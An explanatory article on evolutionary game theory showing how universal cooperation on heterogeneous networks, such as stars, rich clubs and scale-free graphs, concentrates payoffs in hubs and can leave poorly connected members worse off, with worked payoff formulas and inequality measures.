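# How cooperation on networks concentrates payoffs in hubs and harms poorly connected members

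## Cooperation by donation on an unequal network

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when successful members leave more offspring or attract more imitators. In much of this work, cooperation means specifically that a member gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others. On a network, those others are the member's neighbours, and what the member gets back depends on its position.

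A network of five members is enough to show the effect. One member, the hub, is linked to each of the other four, and these peripheral nodes are linked only to the hub. Suppose that every member spends 1 unit on a gift worth 2 units and divides it equally among its neighbours. Each peripheral node gives its whole gift to the hub, which receives 8 units for a net gain of 7. The hub's own gift is split four ways, so each peripheral node receives half a unit for a net loss of half a unit. Together the five members gain 5 units, but each peripheral node would have been better off if nobody had given.

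If the gift were worth 5 units, each of the four peripheral nodes would receive 1.25 and come out slightly ahead, though still far behind the hub. The outcome also depends on how a gift scales with the number of neighbours. In some models the donor makes a separate gift to each neighbour (pp-goods), in some the donor divides one gift among them, as here (ff-goods), and in others every neighbour enjoys the whole of a single gift (pf-goods). The same puzzle remains in all of them: when everyone gives, the hub gains a great deal and the other four may lose, yet giving still spreads under some conditions.

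### The donation game and the public goods game

Take the network away and leave two members who meet once. Each can cooperate, which means paying a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, or defect, which means paying and giving nothing. With b > c > 0, a member's payoff is:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

This is the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) uses it as the main example. In each column the lower entry exceeds the upper one by c, so a member earns c more by defecting, whatever the other member does, because it gets nothing back from its own gift. Two self-interested members therefore both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned b − c if both had cooperated.

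The same logic holds in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Defectors and cooperators receive help at nearly the same rate, but only cooperators give up payoff to help, so defectors earn more on average. Natural selection then drives cooperators to extinction, as Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues recall in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation* (2006).

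A public goods game replaces the pair with a group and a common pool. In the standard version, which Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) review in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, each cooperator in a group of G members contributes 1 unit, the total is multiplied by r, and all G members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. A contributor recovers r/G of its own contribution, whereas a donor in the donation game recovers nothing. A member still does better by not contributing as long as r is smaller than G. In a group of five with r = 3, each member nets 2 units if everyone contributes, but a lone defector among four contributors gets 2.4.

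Pools also change who benefits from whom. On a lattice, each node usually has a group made up of itself and its neighbours, so a node with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups. Two unlinked nodes can then benefit from each other's contributions if they share a neighbour.

### Degree and scale-free networks

A node's degree, written k, is the number of neighbours it has. In a regular network all nodes have the same degree, such as two on a ring or four on a square grid. Every member therefore has the same number of potential donors, and universal cooperation gives them all the same payoff. The unequal outcome in the five-member example requires a heterogeneous network, one whose nodes differ in degree. In that example the average degree is 1.6, and the hub has degree 4.

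Large networks need a more compact description, and the usual one is the degree distribution P(k), the fraction of nodes that have exactly k neighbours. If chance alone decides which pairs of nodes have a link, with the same probability for every pair, most degrees fall close to the average and nodes with many times the average practically never occur. A scale-free network has a much longer tail. Its degree distribution follows a power law,

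P(k) ∝ k^(−γ),

at least for large k, where the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast the tail falls. Doubling the degree divides the share of nodes by 2^γ, which is 8 when γ = 3, and the factor is the same whether one goes from 10 neighbours to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. No particular degree marks the point beyond which hubs stop appearing.

*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) made the idea prominent. They estimated γ at about 2.3 for film actors who had appeared together, 2.1 for web pages, 3 for scientific citations and roughly 4 for the power grid of the western United States. They also proposed a mechanism called preferential attachment. The network grows one node at a time, and each new node links to m existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. Older nodes therefore gain links faster than newer ones, a process Barabási and Albert called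 "rich-gets-richer". The mechanism produces a power law with γ = 3 for any m.

The formula also shows how unequal such a network is. The share of nodes with at least k neighbours is roughly (m/k)², and the average degree is 2m, so about three quarters of the nodes have fewer neighbours than the average, while one node in 400 has at least ten times the average. If help flows along links, most members receive less of it than the average member does.

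Researchers disagree about how many real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, fitted power laws to 927 network data sets and found the strongest grade of evidence in only 4 percent of them, while 52 percent met the weakest grade. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. They add in the 2019 journal version that for most of the networks a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, fits at least as well as a power law. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that real data never follow a pure power law, and that scale-free networks are considerably less rare under a definition that tolerates deviations.

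Part of the trouble is the fitting. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, shows that the fitted γ for one network of physics co-authors is about 7 or about 4, depending on how many of the best-connected nodes the procedure can include. An exponent reported for a single real network therefore deserves some caution.

The unequal distribution of payoffs requires a wide spread of degrees but not a power law, so the dispute matters less here than it might seem to. The five-member network has no power law, yet it produces one winner and four losers. Broido and Clauset themselves describe the networks in their collection as generally heavy-tailed. Scale-free networks are best treated here as a convenient extreme case that simulations can generate at any size.

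### Evolution by imitation

Each member in these models has a fixed strategy, cooperate or defect, which it plays with all its neighbours, and it adds up what it earns. In the version that Ohtsuki and colleagues use, a cooperator with k neighbours, of whom i also cooperate, earns bi − ck, since it loses c for every neighbour and receives b from each one that cooperates. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Members do not choose a strategy by studying the payoffs. From time to time a member copies a neighbour's strategy, and strategies that earn more tend to be copied more often. The same mathematics describes genetic evolution, where strategies spread through reproduction instead of imitation.

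Adding payoffs instead of averaging them affects how nodes compare. When payoffs are added, a hub surrounded by forty cooperators collects forty benefits and appears far more successful than a peripheral node with the same strategy. Allen and colleagues average payoffs over neighbours in their main model, so in a population of cooperators every node scores b − c and the hub no longer appears more successful.

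An update rule states who copies whom. Three of them recur in the literature on networks.

Under pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen member compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff minus its own. This probability is often given by the Fermi function, 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]), where K measures how noisy the decision is. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. As K approaches zero, the probability approaches one for a richer neighbour and zero for a poorer one.

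Under death-birth updating, a random member dies or abandons its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place. Each neighbour's chance is proportional to its fitness, a measure of success that rises with payoff. The replaced member's own payoff has no effect on the process.

Imitation updating, in the technical sense, follows the same procedure, except that the member can also keep its present strategy, weighted by its own fitness.

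In all three cases, members can copy each other's strategies but not their positions in the network. A peripheral node that copies a prosperous, cooperating hub takes on the hub's costs of giving without gaining its links. On the five-member network, a peripheral node can copy only the hub.

### Fixation probability and weak selection

If members only copy and never experiment, a finite population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. Chance affects which, so theorists work with the fixation probability of cooperation, which is the probability that a single cooperator placed at a random node among defectors eventually spreads its strategy to the whole population. If the game did not affect who copies whom, this probability would be 1/N, because a randomly chosen member would have a one in N chance of being the one whose strategy takes over. Selection favours the emergence of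 cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Allen and colleagues also compare it with the fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators, and say that selection favours cooperation over defection when the cooperator's probability is larger.

Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's strategy takes over the population more often than a neutral one would. In a population of 100, the neutral benchmark is 1 percent, so a strategy that takes over 1.2 percent of the time counts as favoured, even though it dies out in nearly every run. A network's critical ratio is the value of b/c above which selection favours cooperators over defectors on that network.

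Most exact results of this kind assume weak selection, meaning that the game affects fitness only slightly. Ohtsuki and colleagues write fitness as 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w the intensity of selection. With w = 0.01, the hub that earned 7 in the opening example has a fitness of 1.06, and a peripheral node that earned −0.5 has a fitness of 0.985. Although their payoffs differ by 7.5 units, the hub is only about 8 percent more likely to be copied when the two compete. The usual justification for assuming weak selection is that many things besides this game determine how well somebody does.

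There is also a mathematical reason to assume weak selection. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient general method can predict the winning strategy on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For weak selection, Allen and colleagues derived an exact condition that holds on any network. Their simulations suggest that it stays accurate when cooperating reduces a member's fitness by up to about 2.5 percent. Beyond that range, the formulas are at most a guide, and a simulation in which payoffs dominate fitness can give a different result on the same network.

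### Wealth, harm and spread

*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2020) brings together three easily confused questions: whether universal cooperation raises the population's total wealth, whether it leaves anyone worse off than universal defection would, and whether cooperation spreads.

When each of the N members makes one gift of cost c and total value b, universal cooperation adds N(b − c) to total wealth, which is positive whenever b exceeds c, regardless of who is linked to whom. Individual members can still be worse off. Universal defection gives everyone exactly 0, so any member with a negative payoff under universal cooperation is worse off than under universal defection. Cooperation that leaves even one member worse off in this way is harmful cooperation. These calculations don't involve an update rule. An update rule is needed to determine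 whether cooperation spreads, because that depends on how the payoffs of members who compete to be copied compare while the population still contains both cooperators and defectors.

Cooperation can benefit every member of a network without being favoured by selection. Suppose that the hub and peripheral nodes of a star each incur a cost c for every neighbour they help, and that each neighbour helped receives a larger benefit b. If all of them cooperate, every node gains, since each link brings b − c to the node at either end. Yet Allen and colleagues found that under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs and weak selection, cooperation is never favoured on a star, however large b is. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak found that on other heterogeneous networks, selection can favour cooperators even when the total costs of their giving exceed the total benefits, so that the population's total payoff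 falls as cooperation spreads.

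## How the number of neighbours turns into payoff

Once everybody cooperates, a member's payoff depends only on the network and on the kind of good that its members give. The calculation is plain bookkeeping: add up what a member receives from its neighbours and subtract what it pays. In the notation of McAvoy and colleagues, a cooperator i gives its neighbour j a benefit B_ij at a cost of C_ij. The payoff of i is therefore

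u_i = Σ_j (B_ji − C_ij),

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. The subscripts change places between the two terms because i's income depends on how its neighbours give, while i's expenses depend on how i itself gives. On a heterogeneous network the two can be very far apart.

### Three kinds of good

Goods differ in whether neighbours have to share a gift, and in whether a donor with more neighbours pays more.

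A pp-good (proportional benefits, proportional costs) amounts to a separate gift for each neighbour. A cooperator with k neighbours pays ck, and each neighbour receives b. The donation game, played once with every neighbour, is an example. Such goods are expensive for hubs, which need a large pool of wealth to pay for all their neighbours, as Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*.

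An ff-good (fixed benefits, fixed costs) costs the donor c in total and provides a total benefit of b, split equally among the donor's k neighbours, so each receives b/k. A pf-good (proportional benefits, fixed costs) also costs the donor c in total, but each neighbour receives the full b. A donor with 100 neighbours therefore creates 100 times as much value as a donor with one, at the same cost.

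The same substance can be a different type of good depending on how it is given. McAvoy and colleagues use the example of blood, which is a rival good, meaning that one recipient's use leaves less for the others. A donor who tries to give everyone in need as much as possible, at a potentially huge personal sacrifice, supplies something close to a pp-good. A donor who gives one modest, fixed amount for several patients to share supplies an ff-good. Upkeep of a park is a pf-good, because it takes the same amount of a volunteer's time or money however many neighbours walk there, and one visitor's enjoyment doesn't normally reduce another's. Open-source software, podcasts and published scientific findings are ordinarily pf-goods too.

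A fourth combination has a fixed benefit but a cost for each recipient. It could describe a divisible good that the donor has to deliver separately to each neighbour. McAvoy and colleagues consider it less natural than the other three and mostly leave it aside.

Other work has since adopted these labels. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) compares pf- and ff-goods and finds qualitatively the same results for when selection favours cooperators. The two kinds of goods can still differ in the payoffs that members end up with.

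### The payoff formulas

Write k_i for the degree of node i. With pp-goods, each link brings i a benefit b and costs it c. With pf-goods, each link brings b, but i pays c only once. With ff-goods, i also pays c once, and each neighbour j sends it one part in k_j of a gift worth b. Universal cooperation therefore gives node i:

| Good | Payoff of node i |
|---|---|
| pp | k_i(b − c) |
| ff | b·S_i − c, where S_i = Σ_j 1/k_j over i's neighbours j |
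| pf | b·k_i − c |

The neighbour sum, S_i, is the total of the fractions of a gift that member i receives from its neighbours. A member whose three neighbours have 2, 4 and 4 neighbours of their own has a neighbour sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so it receives exactly as much as it gives.

On a regular network of degree k, every neighbour sum has k terms of 1/k and so equals 1. The payoffs are then k(b − c) for pp-goods, b − c for ff-goods and kb − c for pf-goods. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, they are 4(b − c), b − c and 4b − c. Dividing both b and c by k turns the pp-payoff into the ff-payoff, and dividing only c by k turns it into the pf-payoff. Because the goods differ only in how b and c are scaled, researchers who worked with regular networks had little reason to tell them apart.

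No such conversion works on a heterogeneous network, where k differs from node to node. The pp- and pf-payoffs still depend only on a node's own degree, but the ff-payoff also depends on the degrees of its neighbours. Under ff-goods, a member gains most from a neighbour who has no other neighbours. For example, a member with two such neighbours has a neighbour sum of 2, while a member with ten neighbours who each have twenty neighbours has a neighbour sum of 0.5.

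Payoff still rises with degree on average. A node with k links can be reached through any of them, so a randomly chosen link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where P(k) is the degree distribution and ⟨k⟩ the average degree. The average of 1/k over nodes reached this way is the sum of P(k)/⟨k⟩ over all k, which equals 1/⟨k⟩. If the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, a node with k_i neighbours can expect a neighbour sum of k_i/⟨k⟩ and a payoff of b·k_i/⟨k⟩ − c. With b = 2c, members with less than half the average degree can expect a net loss.

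The totals also differ. In a network with N members and L links, ff-goods produce a total gain of N(b − c), pp-goods produce 2L(b − c), and pf-goods produce 2Lb − Nc. The total for pf-goods is positive whenever b/c exceeds N/(2L), which is 1 divided by the average degree. A pf-good can therefore enrich the population even if its benefit to any one neighbour is smaller than its cost.

### The star with five members

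On a star of one hub and four peripheral nodes, with b = 2 and c = 1, the formulas give:

| Good | Hub | Each peripheral node | Total | Hub's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pp | 4 | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| ff | 7 | −0.5 | 5 | 140% |
| pf | 7 | 1 | 11 | 64% |

A peripheral node has only one neighbour, so in every row it gives up 1 and sends the hub a gift worth 2. The hub always receives 8, so the rows differ only in the hub's own giving. With pp-goods the hub gives up 4 and sends out 8, with ff-goods it gives up 1 and sends out 2, and with pf-goods it gives up 1 and sends out 8.

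The payoffs in the pp-row are unequal but harm no one, since they are all positive. On a star of any size, the hub holds exactly half of the wealth from pp-goods, because every link brings b − c to both its ends and the hub is at one end of every link.

For a star with N members, McAvoy and colleagues give the payoff gap between the hub and a peripheral node as (N − 2)(b − c) for pp-goods, (N − 2)b for pf-goods and bN(N − 2)/(N − 1) for ff-goods. The gap for pp-goods closes as b falls towards the cost c, because the hub's total cost grows with its income. For pf- and ff-goods, the hub and the peripheral nodes bear the same cost, so the hub keeps its whole income advantage whatever the value of c.

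### A rich club of six

A rich club is like a star but has m central nodes instead of one. Each central node is linked to every other node, and the n peripheral nodes are linked only to the central ones. McAvoy and colleagues use the rich club as an abstraction of an oligarchy and say that similar structures arise in corporate hierarchies and the funding of academic institutions.

With m = 6 and n = 100, and again with ff-goods, b = 2 and c = 1, a central node has 105 neighbours and a peripheral node has 6. A central node receives 1/6 of a gift from each of the 100 peripheral nodes and 1/105 of a gift from each of the other five central nodes. Its neighbour sum is 100/6 + 5/105, or about 16.71, and its payoff is 2 × 16.71 − 1, or about 32.4. A peripheral node receives 1/105 of a gift from each of the six central nodes, so its neighbour sum is about 0.057 and its payoff is about −0.89.

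The 106 members together gain 106 units. The six central members gain about 194.6 and the 100 peripheral members lose about 88.6, so the centre holds about 184 percent of total wealth. The peripheral members give the centre gifts worth 200 units and receive about 11.4 back.

A share can exceed 100 percent because losses are subtracted from total wealth. If some members have negative payoffs, the rest must hold more than the total. Here the centre holds the 106 units that cooperation created plus the 88.6 units that the periphery lost. Similarly, if one business partner earns 150 and the other loses 50, their joint profit is 100, and the first partner holds 150 percent of it.

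Such percentages depend heavily on how small the total is, so the payoffs themselves are a safer guide to who gains and who loses. On the five-member star with ff-goods and c = 1, the hub's share is 95 percent when b = 5, 140 percent when b = 2 and 680 percent when b = 1.1. The hub's payoff falls from 19 to 7 to 3.4 over the same range, but its share rises because the total shrinks faster, from 20 to 5 to 0.5. At b = c the total is zero and the share is undefined.

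As n grows with m fixed, each central node's payoff under ff-goods increases without limit, while each peripheral node's payoff approaches −c, because peripheral nodes contribute in full and receive almost nothing. On the same network of 106 nodes, each central node gets 105 and each peripheral node 6 with pp-goods, compared with 209 and 11 with pf-goods. The six central nodes together receive 51 percent of the total payoff with pp-goods and 53 percent with pf-goods. Those are still large shares for six members out of 106, but no member loses with either type of good.

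Members can give different kinds of goods. McAvoy and colleagues suggest reading the centre as a group of radio producers and the periphery as their listeners. The programmes are pf-goods, and the listeners' donations can be ff-goods. With b = 2 and c = 1, each listener receives the full benefit from all six producers and ends up with 6 × 2 − 1 = 11, instead of −0.89. A producer gets about 42.3. The listeners do exactly what the peripheral nodes did before, and the producers give up no more than the central nodes did. The peripheral nodes lost out because each central node divided its donation among 105 recipients.

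### When universal cooperation harms somebody

With pp-goods, every payoff is b − c multiplied by a positive number, so all members gain if b exceeds c. If b is less than c, all members lose, and hubs lose most.

With pf-goods, a node with at least one neighbour gets at least b − c. Nodes can therefore lose only if b is below c, and then those with fewer than c/b neighbours do. Total wealth can still rise. If b = 0.8 and c = 1 on the five-member star, the hub gains 2.2 and each peripheral node loses 0.2, so total wealth rises by 1.4.

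With ff-goods, harm can occur even when b exceeds c. Node i has a negative payoff if b·S_i is less than c, or equivalently if b/c is less than 1/S_i. For nobody to lose, b/c has to reach 1/S_i for every node, and the most demanding node is the one with the smallest neighbour sum. Hence

no-harm ratio for ff-goods = 1 / (smallest neighbour sum).

On the five-member star, a peripheral node has a neighbour sum of 1/4, so the no-harm ratio is 4. In the rich club of 106 members, the ratio is 105/6, so a gift must be worth 17.5 times its cost for peripheral members to break even, although total wealth is positive whenever a gift is worth more than it costs.

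A node is in the worst possible position when its only neighbour is the best-connected hub. Every neighbour adds at least 1/k_max to a node's neighbour sum, where k_max is the largest degree in the network. The smallest possible sum is therefore a single term of 1/k_max, so the no-harm ratio can never exceed k_max. Peripheral nodes in the rich club receive from six hubs, so the no-harm ratio there is 17.5 rather than 105. McAvoy and colleagues report a no-harm ratio of 34 for a network of scientific coauthors, the value that results when a scientist's only coauthor has 34 coauthors.

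With ff-goods, this kind of harm occurs in every connected network whose degrees are not all equal: some member loses whenever b is only slightly larger than c. In such a network, at least one node of the smallest degree, k_min, has a neighbour with a larger degree. Its neighbour sum has k_min terms, none greater than 1/k_min and at least one smaller, so the sum is less than 1. How serious the harm becomes depends on how unequal the degrees are and on who is linked to whom.

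### Benefits that cover the cost on every link

No member can be harmed if none loses on any of its links. McAvoy and colleagues call a behaviour pairwise mutually beneficial if B_ji is at least as large as C_ij for every pair of members, and strictly larger for at least one pair. Each member then receives from each neighbour at least as much as it gives up for that neighbour. Its payoff is the sum of the differences between what it receives and what it gives up, so it cannot be negative.

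With pp-goods, the condition holds on every network if b exceeds c. With pf-goods, a node with k_i neighbours spends c/k_i on each of them and receives b from each, so the condition requires b/c to be at least 1/k_min. Nobody has a negative payoff once b/c reaches this same value.

The ff-case is more demanding. Node i spends c/k_i on neighbour j and receives b/k_j, so it avoids a loss on the link only if b/c is at least k_j/k_i. This must hold in both directions, so b/c must be at least the largest ratio between the degrees of any two neighbours. On a regular network that ratio is 1, and b > c is enough. The ratio is 4 on the five-member star and 17.5 in the rich club, and these are also the no-harm ratios of those networks.

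The condition is sufficient to prevent harm but not necessary, because a member's gain on one link can offset its loss on another. Suppose two new links join the star's four peripheral nodes in pairs. The hub still has degree 4, but each peripheral node now has degree 2 and a neighbour sum of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. This lowers the no-harm ratio from 4 to 4/3, whereas mutual benefit on every link would require b/c to be at least 2. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, a peripheral node loses 0.125 on its link to the hub but gains 0.25 on its link to its partner, for a net gain of 0.125.

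Repeating the interaction does not have this effect. McAvoy and colleagues also consider tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies each neighbour's previous move towards that neighbour. If everyone plays it, everyone cooperates in every round, so the payoffs per round are the same as under unconditional cooperation. With ff-goods, a peripheral node on the star still loses half a unit per round.

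### Giving everything to one neighbour

A donor may be unable or unwilling to divide a gift worth b. If the donor gives the whole gift to one neighbour at random, each of its k neighbours receives b with probability 1/k, so the expected amount is b/k, the same as with an ff-good. McAvoy and colleagues give double-blind peer review as an example, where the referee does the work and the journal decides whose paper benefits from it.

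On the five-member star with b = 2 and c = 1, the hub still gets 7 in every round. Of the four peripheral nodes, one receives the hub's gift and gains 1, while the other three receive nothing and lose 1 each. Over many rounds, each peripheral node averages −0.5. McAvoy and colleagues prove that the two ways of giving also have the same critical ratio under weak selection, where only expected payoffs count.

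The equivalence depends on cooperators choosing a recipient at random each time. In the model of Meng and colleagues, they keep the same recipients throughout the game. If each cooperator has one recipient and everyone cooperates, a member's payoff is b times the number of neighbours who give to it, minus c. On the star, the peripheral node that the hub gives to always gains 1, and the other three always lose 1. Raising b would not help those three, because they never receive anything. Meng and colleagues found that cooperation emerges most easily when poorly connected nodes mostly give to their best-connected neighbours, and hubs to their least-connected ones. Some peripheral nodes then receive a hub's entire gift, but a hub with many peripheral neighbours can give to only one of them.

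### Other ways of counting

All the payoffs so far are sums over a node's links. Dividing each sum by the node's number of neighbours equalises payoffs with pp-goods, but not with the other two kinds. On the five-member star with ff-goods, the hub's average is 7/4 = 1.75 and a peripheral node's is still −0.5. A node with a negative total also has a negative average, because dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign.

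Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, argue that averaging payoffs means members in different positions are in effect playing different games, because the same exchange between two cooperators counts in full for a peripheral node but only fractionally for a hub. They therefore consider summed payoffs the only meaningful basis for comparing heterogeneous networks. However, they also note that interactions take time, so a hub may not manage to interact with all the neighbours that a sum would count.

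A hub can keep a large advantage even when members have limited time. If each member starts one encounter with a random neighbour, it takes part in that encounter and in an average of 1/k_j encounters started by each neighbour j. The expected total is 1 + S_i, where S_i is the same neighbour sum as in the ff-payoff. On the five-member star, the hub has 5 encounters on average and each peripheral node has 1.25. If every encounter between cooperators gives both sides b − c = 1, the hub still earns four times as much as a peripheral node.

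Common pools reduce the effect of fixed costs but do not remove it. In the public goods games that Perc and colleagues review, a cooperator either contributes a fixed amount to each of its k + 1 pools or divides a fixed total among them. If everyone puts 1 unit into each pool and the contents are multiplied by r, a member earns (k + 1)(r − 1), so nobody loses if r exceeds 1. If everyone instead divides 1 unit among their pools, the hub of the five-member star puts 0.2 into each of five pools and a peripheral node puts 0.5 into each of two. With r = 2, the hub earns 2.68 and a peripheral node earns 0.58. Peripheral nodes lose only if r is below about 1.27, compared with a no-harm ratio of 4 for ff-goods. The threshold is lower because they recover part of their own contributions and also benefit from each other's through the hub's pool.

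A peripheral node can still lose in a particular pool. In its own pool, it contributes 0.5, the hub contributes 0.2, and they split the proceeds equally. With r = 1.2, the peripheral node gets back only 0.42. *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games* (2016) calls connections that leave a member worse off in this way "negative links", and describes them as usual on heterogeneous networks when each player has a fixed total to contribute.

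Hubs belong to more pools, so payoffs are unequal across the network even when each pool is shared equally. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) quantifies this inequality in a related game in which every member cooperates and each pool divides its resources equally between a node and its neighbours. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one member has everything, is about 0.312 on a large network grown by preferential attachment with two links for each new node.

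## How large the concentration is on scale-free and real networks

For networks with thousands of members, researchers usually summarise payoffs with the Gini coefficient, the share of total payoff that a top fraction of members holds, and the share of members with a negative payoff. These measures can move in opposite directions on the same network, so whether cooperation appears to raise or lower inequality depends partly on which one is used.

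### Measuring inequality when some payoffs are negative

The Gini coefficient compares every pair of members. It is the sum of the payoff differences over all pairs, divided by N − 1 times the total payoff:

G = Σ_{i<j} |u_i − u_j| / [(N − 1) · Σ_i u_i].

Dividing by N − 1 makes G exactly 1 if one member has everything. Some authors divide by N instead, which makes little difference on a large network.

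G is only guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 if nobody has a negative payoff. Losses reduce the total, so G can exceed 1, just as the hub's share can exceed 100 percent, and it grows without limit as the total approaches zero. If the total is negative, so is G. Under universal defection every payoff is zero, so G is undefined.

Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, avoid the problem by dividing by the sum of absolute payoffs, Σ|u_i|, instead of the total payoff. Two payoffs cannot differ by more than the sum of their absolute values, so this normalised version cannot exceed 1. Abián and colleagues set it to 0 when all payoffs are zero, and also report the share of members with a negative payoff, which they call harm prevalence.

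On the five-member star with ff-goods and c = 1, the measures come out as follows:

| b | Hub | Each peripheral node | Ordinary Gini | Normalised Gini | Members who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | −0.725 | 8.25 | 0.65 | 80% |

The normalised Gini is bounded, but it is highest in the row where nobody loses and lowest in the row where the peripheral nodes lose most. It counts a large loss as a large holding, which makes deeply indebted peripheral nodes look more like rich hubs. The normalised Gini should therefore be reported with the share of nodes that lose.

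### A power law of degrees becomes a power law of payoffs

When everyone cooperates with pp-goods, a node's payoff is its degree times b − c. That factor cancels from every relative measure of inequality, so payoffs are exactly as unequal as degrees.

For a power law, the inequality follows from the exponent γ alone. Treat degree as a continuous quantity and suppose that the power law holds from the smallest degree, k_min, upwards. The fraction of nodes with at least k neighbours is then

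p = (k/k_min)^(−(γ − 1)).

Each of these nodes counts in proportion to its degree, which makes the exponent smaller by one. Together they have a fraction (k/k_min)^(−(γ − 2)) of all link ends. Eliminating k gives

share of the top fraction p = p^((γ − 2)/(γ − 1)).

The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal that represents equal shares, which works out at 1/(2γ − 3).

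| γ | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 22% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 21.5% | 46% | 0.50 |
| 2.3 | 35% | 59% | 0.63 |
| 2.1 | 66% | 81% | 0.83 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. Four of the rows correspond to Barabási and Albert's estimates for real networks, from the power grid (γ of roughly 4) down to web pages (2.1). Small errors in γ matter a lot near 2, where the average degree of an infinite network would become infinite. The lowest rows overstate the concentration on any network of modest size, because no node can have more than N − 1 neighbours.

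The continuous approximation can be checked against preferential attachment with two links per newcomer. In a large network grown this way, the exact share of nodes with degree k is 12/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], and the average degree is 4. The best-connected 1 percent, which are the nodes with at least 24 neighbours, have 12 percent of all link ends, and the Gini coefficient is 0.39. The continuous formula gives slightly lower values, 10 percent and 0.33, because the smallest degrees do not follow a pure power law.

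### Fixed costs and the poorly connected half

The same network shows how much more unequal ff-goods are. Recall that if the degrees of neighbours are unrelated and the average degree is ⟨k⟩, a node with k neighbours has an average payoff of

b·k/⟨k⟩ − c.

Income is proportional to degree, as with pp-goods, but everyone pays the same cost c. With ⟨k⟩ = 4, b = 1.5 and c = 1, a node with 2 neighbours has an average payoff of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, a node with 3 gets 0.125, and a node with 24 gets 8. Exactly half of the nodes have degree 2, so half of the population loses on average even though each gift is worth 1.5 times its cost.

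The three kinds of good compare as follows, if every node receives the average payoff for its degree:

| Good | Share of the top 1% | Ordinary Gini | Normalised Gini | Members who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pp | 12% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0% |
| pf | 14% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0% |
| ff | 34% | 1.17 | 0.78 | 50% |

The hubs have the same number of links in all three rows. With ff-goods, the fixed cost takes two thirds of the average member's income, so the remainder is small and goes mostly to members whose income is far above average.

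The assumption about neighbours' degrees understates how much nodes of degree 2 lose with ff-goods. Apart from the few nodes that started the network, a node of degree 2 has only the two neighbours it chose on arrival. Each neighbour has at least three links, including the one to this node, so the node receives at most a third of a gift from each. At b/c = 1.5 it can at best break even, and it loses if either neighbour has more than 3 links. Because a new node chooses its neighbours in proportion to their degree, its expected payoff on arrival is about −0.45 instead of −0.25. This payoff falls further as its neighbours acquire more links.

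### A million simulated networks

McAvoy and colleagues generated a million preferential-attachment networks of 100 nodes, in which each newcomer formed one link instead of two. They calculated each network's critical ratio under pairwise comparison and weak selection, then the payoffs at that ratio when everyone cooperated. With ff-goods, a majority of members, but never all, were worse off than if everyone had defected.

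The shape of these networks explains most of the result. When each new node joins with a single link, about two thirds of the nodes never get another. Such a node's only neighbour has at least one other neighbour, so the node receives at most half a gift and loses whenever b/c is below 2. The critical ratios for ff-goods were often below 1, and at those ratios these nodes lose heavily.

A critical ratio below 1 also means that total payoff at the threshold is negative. The ordinary Gini and the hubs' percentage of the total are then meaningless, and the number of losers is the most useful of the three measures. Hubs can still gain, because a node with a large enough neighbour sum earns more than c even when b is smaller than c. For pp-goods, the critical ratio was above 1 on every network, so selection never favoured a pp-good that left anyone worse off.

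These calculations show what payoffs would be if everyone cooperated on small tree-like networks, where poorly connected nodes are about as exposed as they can be.

### Scientists and a karate club

Real networks have closed triangles, clusters and correlations between neighbours' degrees, all of which change the neighbour sums. McAvoy and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on a network of 379 scientists, in which two scientists are linked if they have written a paper together. The links are real, but the goods and the imitation are part of the model, so the calculation does not measure what the scientists gained from collaborating.

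Under imitation updating, they found these critical ratios:

| Good | Critical ratio | Who loses at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| pp | 7.21 | Nobody |
| ff | 2.57 | 75 of 379 scientists |
| pf | 0.85 | Scientists with a single coauthor |

The last entry follows from the payoff formula. At b = 0.85 and c = 1, one coauthor brings in 0.85, which is less than the cost, and two bring in 1.70.

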